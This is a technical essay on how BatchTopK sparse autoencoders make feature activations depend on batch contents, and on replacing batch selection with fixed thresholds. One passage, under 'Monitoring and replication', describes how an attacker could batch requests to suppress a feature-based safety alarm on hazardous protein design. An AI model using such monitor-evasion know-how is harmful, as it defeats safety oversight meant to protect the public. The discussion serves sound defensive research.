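Ablation has a similar problem when it is done before selection. Setting a feature to zero after selection removes that feature and leaves the others unchanged. Setting its pre-activation to zero before selection also frees a slot wherever the feature had been active, and the next-largest values in the batch fill those slots. If the feature was active on 500 tokens, the experiment removes 500 values and adds up to 500 others, on whichever tokens have the strongest candidates. The measured effect then combines the removal and the additions.

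Batch dependence can distort the checks Barez and colleagues recommend for a feature's necessity (whether ablating it removes the concept from the model's responses) and specificity (whether its causal effect matches its concept). If a redundant feature for the same concept sits just below the cutoff, it may take the slot freed by the ablation, and the ablated feature will look unnecessary. Whether it gets the slot depends on how strongly features activate on the other inputs in the batch. If an unrelated feature takes the slot instead, its own effects can make the ablated feature look less specific.

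*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses interchange interventions to test causal hypotheses. The researcher takes the values of some features on a second input, inserts them into the model's run on the first, and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. With batch-selected features, an inserted value could be 1.2 or zero depending on the batch the second input ran in. A prediction might then fail because of the cutoff rather than because the hypothesis is wrong.

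Gradient attribution approximates the results of many separate ablations with less compute. It estimates a feature's contribution to an output by multiplying the feature's value by the output's gradient with respect to that value. If the value is 1.2 and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is 0.6. In a batch where the cutoff is 1.3, the feature's value is set to zero, so the estimate is also zero.

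Gradients also fail to reveal batch dependence. Stevens's code implements BatchTopK by multiplying the pre-activations by a mask that is 1 for each selected value and 0 for the rest. The mask changes only when a value crosses the cutoff, so between crossings the gradient of one input's features with respect to another input's pre-activations is exactly zero. Inputs affect each other only through jumps at the crossings, which the gradient doesn't include. Replacing the other inputs and encoding the batch again would expose the dependence.

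### Monitoring and replication

Some researchers hope to use features as alarms. *VFUSE* identifies features that are selectively active on hazardous protein designs and proposes using them to monitor design models while they run. If its SAEs used batch selection, whether a request set off the alarm would depend on the other requests the server was processing at the same time. Large values elsewhere in the batch could suppress a real warning, and if the other values were small, a weak value that would normally be discarded could get through. The SAEs in *VFUSE* avoid this problem because they use a fixed threshold.

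An attacker might exploit this by sending requests designed to produce many large values. To switch off an alarm feature ranked 1,000 places above the cutoff, the attacker's tokens would have to produce enough values larger than the alarm's to outnumber the slots those tokens add by at least 1,000. That may be hard in practice, and the attacker's requests must share a batch with the target request. The more ordinary danger is that investigators could not reproduce an alarm. If they rerun the suspicious request alone, the batch is different and the alarm may not go off. They would need the original batch, which contains other people's data, or at least a record of its cutoff.

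Another research team would face the same difficulty. *BatchTopK sparse autoencoder over BrainLM token activations*, the documentation for an SAE trained on a model of brain scans, warns that the cutoff depends on the batch being encoded, so rerunning the SAE in different batches "will not reproduce its own training-time activations". The download therefore includes a fixed threshold along with the weights. Without it, a second team would need exactly the same batches as the first to reproduce the activations.

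Batch dependence can make two teams disagree about the same feature of the same SAE on the same activation vector, which ought to be the easiest result to replicate. A separate, better-known problem is that SAEs trained from different random starting points learn different features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features remain the same.

A fixed threshold doesn't make replication perfect, because the language model's own activations can vary slightly between batches. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that, on a single GPU with fixed weights, running a prompt alone instead of in a batch of 50 changed the model's most probable next token for 1.0% of prompts. An SAE that selects its active features across a batch adds to this variation.

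### When the batch is a single text

Analysts often look at one text at a time, so the natural batch is that text's tokens. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activation vector can't depend on later tokens. Batch selection removes this restriction inside the SAE, because the first token's cutoff depends on every token in the text, including the last.

Suppose a feature has a pre-activation of 1.4 on the second token of a text. If a researcher encodes only the first ten tokens, the cutoff might be 1.2, and the feature is active on the second token. If the researcher encodes all 200 tokens and the later ones have large pre-activations, the cutoff might be 1.6, and the feature is inactive there, even though the language model's activation on that token hasn't changed. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialized sub-networks, can have a similar problem if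 each sub-network accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch.

Batch dependence is worse than ordinary noise because it affects questions about timing. Researchers may want to know when a model first represents a fact, or whether it has settled on an answer before writing it. With a shared cutoff, when a feature appears to switch on depends partly on what the model wrote afterwards. Live monitoring and later review can also produce different features from the same activations. A monitor that encodes each token as the model generates it has batches of one, so every token gets its k largest features. A reviewer who encodes the finished text as one batch can get a different set.

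The cutoff can also leak information about later tokens into the features of earlier ones. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on the features of a text's first ten tokens to predict whether the model will later refuse a request. If refusals tend to produce unusually large pre-activations, they raise the cutoff for the whole text, so the first ten tokens have fewer active features. The classifier could then appear to predict refusals by counting active features, even though the refusal had already affected that count. It would do worse in live use, where the later tokens don't exist yet.

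Researchers can check for batch dependence by encoding the first part of a text on its own and comparing its features with those the same tokens get when the full text is encoded. The features should match apart from rounding error.

Batches of consecutive tokens also occur in training. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) points out that activations from different texts can't be shuffled when an SAE is trained on its effect on the language model's predictions. Its experiments gave nearly the same results with 2 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch as with 32. However, those SAEs used TopK, which selects features for each token separately, so the result may not hold for BatchTopK.

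### Objections

In a large batch, replacing one token generally has little effect on the other tokens' features. With 4,096 tokens and k = 32, a batch has 131,072 slots. The number of other tokens' features that switch on or off is at most the difference between how many slots the old and new tokens could fill at the old cutoff. If that difference is 80, at most 80 features switch, or about 0.06% of the total. *Priors in Time* simplifies its derivation by assuming the limit of a batch as large as the whole dataset, where the cutoff becomes constant and the dependence vanishes. However, a single prompt may have only a few dozen tokens. Changing the whole batch, for example from web text to computer code, can also move the cutoff far more than replacing one token does, however large the batch is.

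TopK also makes features compete, yet few people call its features meaningless, which is a fair point against objecting to competition itself. Elhage and colleagues hoped that networks could be decomposed into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features, and TopK already does not fully meet that ideal. But the features that compete in TopK are all computed from the same activation vector x. Whether a feature is active is therefore still a function of x, though a complicated one, and anyone who has x and the SAE can compute it.

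A more empirical defence is that the features people care about are strong and rarely lie near the cutoff. The best measurements, which come from TopK SAEs, show that strong features are indeed robust. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested whether features active on a sentence stayed active on a paraphrase. Among the features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

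The same study found that rare features are less stable than common ones. In an SAE with 12,288 features and k = 128, trained on GPT-2, common features stayed active in about 96% of cases. Rare features, defined as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, stayed active in only 58%. Their values also tended to be closer to the cutoff. One was just 0.022 above it, ranked last of the 128 allowed, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content. Researchers train large SAEs partly to find rare, specific features, so the defence is weakest for those features.

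These numbers don't translate directly into an error rate for BatchTopK, because a paraphrase changes the input itself, whereas a new batch leaves the pre-activations alone and moves the cutoff. The fragility also varies between models. In the corresponding SAE for Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features stayed active 93% of the time. The margin, which is the distance between a feature's value and the cutoff, matters for both paraphrases and new batches. If the batch cutoff rises by 0.05, every active feature with a margin below 0.05 switches off and all the others stay on. The damage therefore depends on how far cutoffs move in practice and how many features lie within that distance of the cutoff.

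Finally, a researcher could always encode each input alongside the same reference batch, R. The value of feature i, f<sub>i</sub>(x; R), is then a function of x, and other teams can reproduce it if they have R. Encoding each token separately with R also stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones. However, the researcher has to choose R, and a batch of legal contracts would give different features from one of casual conversation. The SAE's training data are the obvious choice because the weights adapted to the cutoffs in those batches. The threshold supplied with the BrainLM SAE follows this approach, with all 499,000 training activations as the reference batch. A single new input barely changes the cutoff for a batch that large, so there is little reason to keep the batch and recompute the cutoff instead of storing it.

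## Mixed training batches and correlated inference contexts

BatchTopK SAEs train on mixed batches, in which most tokens come from different texts. At inference, the natural batch contains correlated tokens from one prompt, one document or a few similar documents. In 2024, Bussmann and colleagues gave this mismatch as a further reason not to select features across a batch at inference. The batch cutoff in effect estimates the activation level that leaves k features active per token. A large mixed batch estimates that level well for the training data as a whole. A batch from one context gives a level fitted to that context, and the estimate is noisier than one from the same number of tokens drawn from different texts.

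### Activation buffers

A language model processes whole texts, so all the activation vectors for a text become available together. The training software stores activation vectors from many texts in a buffer, shuffles them and draws the SAE's batches from the result. As the buffer empties, the software refills it from new texts. If the software passed the vectors straight to the SAE, a batch of 4,096 tokens would come from just two texts of 2,048 tokens each.

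This practice is older than BatchTopK. Each training step relies on an average over the batch. Tokens from the same passage carry overlapping information, so 4,096 of them give a worse estimate than 4,096 unrelated tokens would. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) shuffled their activations for this reason in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that shuffling a buffer of a million activations was important for Pythia-2.8B with texts of 2,048 tokens. Conmy's earlier experiments had suggested the opposite, but they used GELU-1L, a single-layer model, and texts of 128 tokens.

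Text length could plausibly explain the disagreement, since an unshuffled batch of 4,096 tokens covers 32 texts of 128 tokens but only two of 2,048. However, the models also differed, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues report the finding in a footnote without figures.

A complete shuffle would require storing every activation before training starts. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) reports that one vector from Llama-3.1 8B takes 8 KiB. A million of these vectors fit in about 8 gigabytes, but 1.28 billion need 9.5 tebibytes, so most projects shuffle within a limited window. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) shuffled activations in buckets of about a million for *Gemma Scope*, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used a buffer of the same size in *Building Auditable AI Text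 Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* and gave training instability as their reason for shuffling.

Lieberum and colleagues speculated that a perfect shuffle would not help much, but did not check this systematically. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* cites *Gemma Scope* as showing that shuffling improves performance. That overstates the evidence, because Lieberum and colleagues' account of their training data does not compare shuffled and unshuffled activations.

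Shuffling a million activations works only if the software keeps bringing in new ones. Koriagin and colleagues tested the effect of variety, though not of shuffling, by training BatchTopK SAEs for a fixed number of tokens and varying how many of the activations were distinct. With about 16,000 features and 128 million training tokens, an SAE explained 58% of the variance when it saw the same million activations 128 times, and 64% when every activation was new. In their longest runs, an SAE of this size gained little from more than 20 to 40 million distinct activations.

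Correlation between tokens in the same text makes variety harder to obtain. If tokens were independent, a feature that occurs on a fraction p of tokens would be missing from a buffer of U tokens with probability (1 − p)<sup>U</sup>. For a feature on one token in 100,000 and a buffer of a million tokens, that is about 0.005%. But suppose the feature belongs to a rare subject and occurs 20 times in every 2,048-token text that contains it. Then only about one text in a thousand contains it, the buffer holds about 490 texts, and the chance that the feature is missing rises to about 61%. Koriagin and colleagues recognize that the formula is limited by its assumption of independence and use it only to motivate their experiments.

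### How a context moves the cutoff

Let N(x, t) be the number of features of input x whose pre-activations are at least t. This number can only fall or stay the same as t rises. BatchTopK keeps n × k values from a batch of n inputs, so, ties aside, the batch cutoff is the largest t that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N(x_i, t) = k$$

In a large mixed batch, the average on the left is close to the average over all the training data, so the cutoff is close to a constant t*. In a large batch from one context C, it is close to a different constant, t<sub>C</sub>:

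$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[N(x, t^*)] = k \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[N(x, t_C) \mid C] = k$$

The two cutoffs are equal only if tokens from C have, on average, k features above t*. If they have more, t<sub>C</sub> is higher than t*, and the average token loses the excess. If they have fewer, t<sub>C</sub> is lower, and the average token gains enough features to reach k.

Suppose k = 32 and half the training tokens come from dense texts, which average 48 features per token above t*, and half from sparse texts, which average 16. The overall average is 32, which matches k. If a researcher encodes a dense text of 128 tokens as its own batch, 6,144 values exceed t* but BatchTopK keeps only 4,096. The average token loses 16 features, a third of those it would have had in a mixed batch. A sparse text of the same length has 2,048 values above t*, but BatchTopK still keeps 4,096. The average token gains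 16 features, so half of the active features would have been inactive in a mixed batch.

The second error may be harder to notice because the extra features in the sparse text look like ordinary weak activations. In the dense text, the weakest features disappear, but those that remain would also have been active in training. In the sparse text, the extra features have values between t<sub>C</sub> and t*. Values that small rarely contributed to a reconstruction in training, so the main part of the loss did little to make them accurate.

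How far the cutoff moves depends on how many pre-activations lie close to it. If the average token in the dense text has 40 pre-activations per unit of value just above t*, removing 16 of them raises the cutoff by 0.4. With 400 per unit, removing 16 raises it by only 0.04. The number of features lost is the same in both cases, but in the second they were all within 0.04 of t*.

Real texts seem to differ in density, though the available measurements are indirect. Dugan and colleagues adapted Gemma Scope's SAEs to two collections, one of texts from many domains and one of academic peer reviews, using the same penalty on the number of active features. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the average L0 was 67.8 on the varied texts and 46.4 on the peer reviews. The peer reviews also had about a third fewer active features at the other three layers they tested. This difference is close to the gap between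 48 and 32 in the example. However, the two collections had separate JumpReLU SAEs that each learned their own thresholds, so some of the difference may come from the additional training.

Position in the text probably matters too. Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a text and then rises quickly. For SAEs on the model's main activation vectors, it continues to rise at later positions, but more slowly. The likely explanation is that early tokens have little context to represent, though they measured error rather than the number of active features. A batch of short prompts consists mostly of early tokens, whereas a shuffled training batch draws on every position, so short prompts would tend to have a lower cutoff and some spurious features.

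Subject matter affects results too. Across subsets of the Pile, a large text collection, Gemma Scope's SAEs harmed the language model's predictions least on formulaic mathematics problems and most on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. Lieberum and colleagues attribute the Europarl result to mostly English training data. These differences don't show which way the cutoff would move, because unfamiliar text could produce either more or fewer large pre-activations than familiar text.

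### How much the cutoff fluctuates

Even when a batch is typical of the training data on average, its cutoff varies by chance, and correlation within texts increases this variation. Let σ² be the variance of N(x, t*) across tokens, and let r be the correlation between the counts for two tokens of the same text. Assume that different texts are independent. The total count for a text of L tokens has variance Lσ² from the tokens themselves, plus rσ² for each of the L(L − 1) ordered pairs of tokens. For a batch of G texts, with n = GL tokens in all, the variance of the mean count is therefore

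$$\text{Var}(\bar N) = \frac{G\,[L\sigma^2 + L(L-1)r\sigma^2]}{(GL)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1 + (L-1)r]$$

If tokens were independent, the variance of the batch mean would be σ²/n. Correlation multiplies this variance by 1 + (L − 1)r, where L is the number of tokens per text and r is the correlation between tokens from the same text. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tokens that would give an equally precise estimate of the mean. For 4,096 tokens from 32 texts of 128 tokens, an assumed r of 0.1 gives a factor of 1 + 127 × 0.1 = 13.7 and an effective sample size of about 299.

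The L − 1 in the formula is the number of other tokens in the batch that share a given token's text. Shuffling works by reducing this number. In a buffer of a million activations from texts of 2,048 tokens, two randomly chosen tokens come from the same text with probability about 0.002. A token in a shuffled batch of 4,096 therefore shares the batch with about 8.4 other tokens from its own text on average, compared with 2,047 without shuffling.

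The table applies the formula to batches of 4,096 tokens, with r = 0.1 throughout. The last column gives the standard deviation of the mean number of features above t* per token. It assumes σ = 16, which seems reasonable given that Bussmann and colleagues saw counts from one to more than 80.

| Source of the 4,096 tokens | Variance factor | Effective sample | Typical fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
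| Independent tokens | 1 | 4,096 | 0.25 |
| Shuffled buffer of a million, texts of 2,048 | 1.84 | 2,228 | 0.34 |
| 32 whole texts of 128 | 13.7 | 299 | 0.93 |
| 4 whole texts of 1,024 | 103.3 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 2 whole texts of 2,048 | 205.7 | 20 | 3.6 |

These figures support Lieberum and colleagues' guess about perfect shuffling. A shuffled buffer of a million removes nearly all of the excess variance, so a perfect shuffle could reduce the typical fluctuation only from 0.34 to 0.25. These figures also fit the finding that shuffling mattered for Pythia's long texts, since two texts of 2,048 tokens give a much smaller effective sample than 32 texts of 128. The second comparison is looser because the Pythia SAEs did not select features across a batch. Correlation affected their gradient instead, which would have its own value of r.

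For a batch that consists of a single text, the formula can be rearranged to separate noise from the shift in the cutoff:

$$\text{Var}(\bar N) = \sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{L}\right]$$

Only the second term shrinks as the text gets longer, because the first measures how much the averages of different texts vary. With σ = 16 and r = 0.1, a typical text's average is about 5 features away from k, however long the text is. The dense text in the earlier example, at 16 above k, would be about three standard deviations above k. Such texts would be rare if r were 0.1 and fairly common if it were 0.5.

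Using several similar documents doesn't solve the problem either. The formula assumes that texts are independent, but a hundred contracts may all be dense for the same reason. Adding more contracts then makes the cutoff more stable without bringing it closer to t*.

### How features persist along a text

The value 0.1 for r is only an assumption, and none of these studies measures r itself. The nearest evidence concerns single features. To see how long a feature's signal lasts, *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* compares activation vectors at different distances along a text. Let p<sub>j</sub><sup>(t)</sup> be the extent of the activation vector at token t along the direction of feature j. The persistence of the feature after τ tokens is

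$$R_j(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t+\tau)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}{\mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)} \mid j \text{ active at } t] - \mathbb{E}[p_j^{(t)}]}$$

The denominator is how far the signal exceeds its average when the feature is active, and the numerator is the excess that remains τ tokens later. A value of 1 means the whole excess remains, and 0 means the signal is back to average.

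The measurements covered BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 features and k = 20, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The test texts were natural documents of up to 1,024 tokens and, as a control, sequences of intact sentences taken from different documents, which removed the continuity between sentences. In natural documents, typical persistence declined with token distance τ roughly as τ<sup>−0.32</sup> and was still clearly above zero at 512 tokens, the longest distance tested. In the control, the exponent was between −0.87 and −0.92. Based on these fits, about 26% of the persistence at one token remains after 64 tokens in natural documents, compared with 2% or 3% in the control.

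So BatchTopK features carry a signal from the whole document, even though the SAE encodes each token separately. *Priors in Time* had found a similar dependence in whole activation vectors. The feature-level result also shows that persistence varies widely between features, with some fading almost at once.

These results don't determine r, because a feature's signal can persist while the number of active features stays the same. A text about cosmology might keep its cosmology features active throughout and still average 32 active features per token. But the decay curve shows how r could depend on text length. When correlation falls with distance, r in the formula becomes the average correlation over all pairs of tokens in a text. If the correlation between counts also declined as τ<sup>−0.32</sup>, a correlation of 0.28 between neighbouring tokens would give an average r of 0.1 over 128 tokens.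 With the control's much faster decline, the same neighbouring correlation would give only about 0.02.

If the slower curve continues beyond the 512 tokens tested, r would be about 0.04 for texts of 2,048 tokens, and the effective sample in the last row of the table would be about 47 instead of 20. Treating r as constant therefore exaggerates the penalty for very long texts, but the penalty remains large.

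There is also evidence that context contributes less than expected. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compares activation vectors in context with those for the last token alone, and reports very high cosine similarity (closeness in direction) across all the models and layers tested. In GPT-2 Small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the in-context activations adequately. If the current word largely determines a token's features, neighbouring tokens with different words may have fairly independent counts, and r could be small. However, cosine similarity can overstate how little context contributes. If all activation vectors share a large common component, even unrelated ones point in similar directions, and the smaller remaining part could still carry the features that distinguish one text from another.

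Measuring r directly would be simple. A researcher could encode many documents with one constant threshold, count the active features on each token, and compare the variance between documents with the total variance. The researcher could also use these counts to find how many documents have averages far enough from k for the shift to matter.

### Training on unshuffled text

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* reports similar SAEBench scores after fine-tuning TopK SAEs of about 65,000 features with either 2 or 32 unshuffled sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch. The SAEs had already trained on shuffled activations, and the fine-tuning used 25 million tokens, so the result is limited evidence that correlated batches do little harm.

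Because these were TopK SAEs, the result is reassuring about gradients but is little evidence about cutoffs. A batch of similar tokens produces a noisier or less representative gradient, but for given weights it doesn't change which features are active on each token. Under BatchTopK, batch composition would also change which features are active on each token, and therefore which features receive gradients from it.

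The test also had no shuffled version. Both versions used texts of the same length, so the factor 1 + (L − 1)r was the same for both, and only the number of texts per batch changed. With r = 0.1, the effective sample sizes would be about 20 and 317 tokens. The similar scores suggest that this difference matters little in a short fine-tuning run on a trained SAE, but it may still matter in training from scratch.

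Other results from the same study are harder to interpret. SAEs trained from the start partly on their effect on the language model's predictions scored clearly lower on several SAEBench measures than SAEs trained mainly on reconstruction error. The study suggests that correlation within batches may be the cause and that larger batches might help. But both kinds of SAE trained on the same unshuffled text in the same order, with one sequence of 1,024 tokens per batch, so correlation alone cannot explain the difference. It could contribute only if it does more harm under one training objective than the other. In separate experiments with ReLU SAEs, the average L0 drifted during fine-tuning, possibly because the activations were unshuffled, and keeping it on target required continual adjustment of the sparsity penalty.

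*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* comes closer to testing BatchTopK itself. It introduces an SAE that carries part of each feature's value forward from one token to the next, so the SAE has to train on continuous text. The SAE applies BatchTopK to batches of about 2,048 tokens, or eight sequences of 256. With r = 0.1, such a batch is equivalent to about 77 independent tokens. These SAEs explained 93% of the variance on Pythia-160M and 73% on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 94% and 73% for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs trained on shuffled tokens.

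BatchTopK training can evidently succeed on correlated batches. How much the correlation hurts performance is less clear, because the new design has an advantage that could hide a loss. Its decoder reads the values carried over from earlier tokens as well as the new ones, so it uses several hundred active features instead of about 20. When it was limited to 20, its reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard designs, but the carried-over values still contain information from earlier tokens that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. Training the same ordinary BatchTopK SAE on shuffled and unshuffled text would isolate the effect of correlation.

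### Batches of one token

When the context is a single token (n = 1), the equation for the batch cutoff reduces to N(x, t) = k. This is the TopK rule, which removes the variation between tokens that BatchTopK was designed to allow. With k = 32, a start token that had one active feature in training would have 32, and a token that had 80 would lose 48.

Bussmann and colleagues tested this case in 2024 by training SAEs on GPT-2 Small and then swapping the two rules. TopK performed poorly on an SAE trained with BatchTopK, and so did BatchTopK on an SAE trained with TopK. They concluded that the rule shapes what the SAE learns, and that BatchTopK does more than select higher activations. They cautioned that their results came from a single set of training runs and might depend on details of their setup.

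The first combination occurs when someone encodes tokens one at a time with a BatchTopK SAE and leaves batch selection on. The reverse combination probably does poorly for a different reason. TopK compares pre-activations only within a token, so training with it does little to put pre-activations from different tokens on a common scale. A shared cutoff would then give too many features to tokens whose pre-activations are large overall, and too few to the rest.

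Most contexts fall between a single token and a large mixed batch. In a batch of n tokens from one text, the expected variance of the counts around the batch's own average is

$$\sigma^2\,(1-r)\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

BatchTopK forces the average to k, so this is roughly how much variation between tokens it can preserve. The figure is approximate because moving the cutoff adds or removes different numbers of features on different tokens. With r = 0.1, a batch of one token preserves none of the original variance, two tokens preserve 45%, ten preserve 81%, and a long text preserves nearly 90%. The damage from forcing every token to have k features should therefore fade within the first ten or so tokens. The shift in the cutoff doesn't fade as the text gets longer, so a dense document of 10,000 tokens still loses its 16 features per token.

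## Replacing batch selection with a fixed threshold

The batch affects a BatchTopK SAE only through the cutoff, so replacing the cutoff with a constant removes the dependence completely. The standard repair does this after training and leaves the weights alone. Bussmann and colleagues estimate the constant from a number of batches. They record the smallest positive value that BatchTopK keeps in each batch, then average these minima. With z<sub>ij</sub>(B) for the value of feature j on input i after selection in batch B, the threshold is

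$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_B\left[\min\{z_{ij}(B) : z_{ij}(B) > 0\}\right]$$

At inference, a feature is active if its pre-activation exceeds θ, whatever else is in the batch.

In the earlier example with k = 2, token A shared one batch with token B and another with token C. The smallest values kept in those batches were 1.2 and 3.0, so θ is their mean, 2.1.

| Token | Pre-activations | Active features under batch selection | Active features with θ = 2.1 |
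|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0, 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 | 3 with B, 2 with C | 2 |
| B | 4.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | 1 with A | 1 |
| C | 6.0, 4.5, 2.5, 2.0 | 2 with A | 3 |

A now has two active features in any batch, but the total per batch can vary. The threshold keeps three values in the batch of A and B and five in the batch of A and C, whereas BatchTopK kept four in each. The average over both batches is still two per token.

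The new rule is JumpReLU with the same threshold for every feature. Ablating one feature no longer frees a slot for another, and the end of a text can no longer switch off features at its beginning.

A single threshold makes sense only if all features use a common scale. An SAE could halve the length of a feature's direction and double its values without changing any reconstruction, but the doubled values might exceed θ where the originals didn't. Stevens therefore rescales every direction to length one at each training step.

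*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses a different solution for a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on two models at once, in this case Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. Each feature has one direction per model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in the original model, chat training may have introduced that feature, so the researchers left the lengths free. They multiplied each feature's value by the sum of its two lengths and compared the product with θ. In effect, each feature has its own threshold, equal to θ divided by that sum. With θ = 6, a feature's value must exceed 3 if its lengths add up to 2, or 4 if they add up to 1.5.

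In their results with the fixed threshold, one feature, which they interpret as detecting requests for harmful instructions, reaches 75.8 on one of four test prompts and stays at zero on the other three. Under batch selection, those zeros could have depended on which other prompts were in the batch.

### Accuracy with and without the batch

BatchTopK's developers first tried the fixed threshold in 2024, on SAEs for GPT-2 Small, and it performed slightly better than the batch selection it replaced. They explained that the batch cutoff is a noisier version of the same threshold.

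Assume again that dropping a value v adds v² to the squared error. Over the two batches in the three-token example, each method keeps eight values, but the total error is 13.74 for TopK, 13.11 for BatchTopK and 8.30 for the fixed threshold. BatchTopK can move slots between tokens but not between batches, so it keeps A's 1.2 in the first batch and discards C's 2.5 in the second. A fixed threshold doesn't have this restriction because it in effect treats all the data as one batch.

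The real gain should be much smaller, because large mixed batches have nearly equal cutoffs. Under the earlier assumptions, the average number of features above a constant level fluctuates by about 0.34 per token between shuffled batches of 4,096. If each token has about 40 pre-activations per unit of value near the cutoff, the cutoff fluctuates by less than 0.01. It fluctuates by about 0.13 when each batch is a single 128-token text, so the gain depends on which kind of batch the comparison used.

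The developers cautioned that they had run only one sweep of training settings and that the result might be a fluke of their implementation. Such comparisons also need a check on L0, because a threshold that is slightly too low reduces the error by letting more features through. Still, the result and the argument suggest that removing the dependence does little or no harm on text like the training data. On other text, a fixed threshold can fit badly, and a batch cutoff partly corrects this.

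### Estimating the threshold

The average of the batch minima is close to a typical training cutoff, but it can differ from the threshold at which the average L0 equals k, which researchers may want instead. Minder and colleagues describe their θ as setting the number of active features to k, but their formula computes the average of the batch minima.

In a small example, one unusual batch can move the average cutoff away from the threshold that best matches the target number of active features. Suppose token A also appears in a third batch, with a token E whose pre-activations are 12, 11, 10 and 9. E's features fill all four slots, so that batch's cutoff is 9.0 and the average of the three cutoffs rises to 4.4. At that threshold, the six tokens in the three batches have 1.5 active features on average instead of 2. A threshold of 2.9 would give about 2.2, the closest any single threshold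 can get to 2 here.

The average of minima can also be too low. Suppose each batch contains only dense text or only sparse text from the earlier example, with 48 and 16 features per token respectively above the ideal threshold for k = 32. If the number of features above a threshold halves each time the threshold rises by 1, the dense batches have cutoffs 0.58 above the ideal and the sparse batches have cutoffs 1.0 below it. Their average is about 0.2 too low, so L0 is 37 instead of 32. Estimating θ from large, well-shuffled batches makes both kinds of error small.

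Calibrating the threshold directly avoids these problems. The researcher pools the pre-activations of N training tokens and takes the (N × k)-th largest as the threshold, much as was done for the BrainLM SAE with 499,000 activations. The BatchTopK paper suggested a related method in 2024, tracking the matching percentile during training. With 12,288 features and k = 32, the threshold would be at about the 99.74th percentile of all pre-activations. This calibration fixes only the average number of active features per token. Levinson's separate thresholds, which match each feature's firing rate in training, preserve more of what the SAE learned but take more data to estimate.

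In a normal BatchTopK batch, the recorded minimum is fairly stable, even though the smallest value in a sample is often unrepresentative. It is the 131,072nd largest of about 50 million values, which makes it an ordinary percentile.

The recorded minimum becomes a true extreme only if the batch has fewer positive pre-activations than slots. BatchTopK then keeps every positive value, and the minimum might be 0.001. If this happened in one batch in ten and the other nine had cutoffs of 2.1, the average would fall to 1.89, and token C would gain its fourth feature. This is unlikely with thousands of features and a small k, but it could happen with a small SAE or tiny batches. Taking the median of the minima instead of the mean would limit the effect.

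#### Running averages

Many implementations estimate θ while training is still under way, which costs almost nothing because each step already computes the cutoff. Stevens's code starts θ at zero and updates it after every batch, where c is the smallest positive value kept in that batch and m is a small constant called the momentum:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-m)\,\theta + m\,c$$

Batch normalization keeps its own running statistics in the same way. If the cutoff stays at c, the threshold after T batches is

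$$\theta_T = c\,\left[1 - (1-m)^T\right]$$

With m = 0.01, θ reaches 39% of the cutoff after 50 batches and needs about 460 to reach 99%. If the true cutoff is 2.1, a checkpoint saved after 50 batches would have a threshold of 0.83, which gives token A three active features, B two and C four. The start-up error is negligible in a run of 244,000 steps, but it can distort a short test run or an early checkpoint. Dividing θ<sub>T</sub> by the expression in brackets corrects this error.

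Early training causes a second error because the cutoff changes as the weights change. Some researchers also change k deliberately. For Llama 3.1 8B, Minder and colleagues lowered k from 1,000 to 200 over 5,000 steps to prevent dead features. OpenMOSS's *Train Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to another SAE library, describes a similar optional schedule, which lasts a tenth of the run by default. A larger k lowers the cutoff, so a plain average over all of training would be too low. A running average gives these early values less weight as training continues, and a larger m reduces their weight faster.

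But a larger m makes the estimate noisier. With m = 0.1 and independent fluctuations, the running average is about as precise as a plain average of 19 batches. With m = 0.01, it is as precise as an average of 199, but it trails a steadily changing cutoff by about 99 steps. An average computed after training, with the weights frozen, has neither problem.

The word "momentum" can cause mistakes because programs define it differently. In Stevens's code it is the weight of the newest batch, but in many others it is the weight of the old average. The default in Overcomplete, the library documented by Kempner Institute, is 0.9. Entering 0.9 in Stevens's code would make the threshold depend almost entirely on the latest batch.

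Whichever estimator a researcher uses, they can easily check the final threshold by encoding fresh text of the kind used in training with it and comparing the average L0 with k. A large difference means that the threshold is wrong or that something failed when the SAE was saved.

### When training ends

Libraries differ in how much of this replacement they leave to the user. According to Decode Research, SAELens saves both ordinary BatchTopK SAEs and the Matryoshka variant as JumpReLU SAEs. The saved SAE has a threshold and no batch rule, so users can't leave batch selection on by mistake.

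Overcomplete keeps both batch selection and the fixed threshold in the same object, and the user must switch it to evaluation mode to apply the threshold. The user can print the stored threshold. The library's top_k setting is the number of values to keep across the entire batch, not per input, so a user who enters 50 and trains on batches of 4,096 gets an average of about 0.01 active features per input.

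That convention can also affect the threshold. Suppose top_k is 131,072, which gives 32 features per input in a full batch of 4,096. If the last batch has only 1,024 inputs, the SAE keeps 128 features per input, and the cutoff drops. Since a running average normally gives its newest value the largest weight, a short last batch can lower the threshold just before the user switches to evaluation mode. Discarding incomplete batches prevents this.

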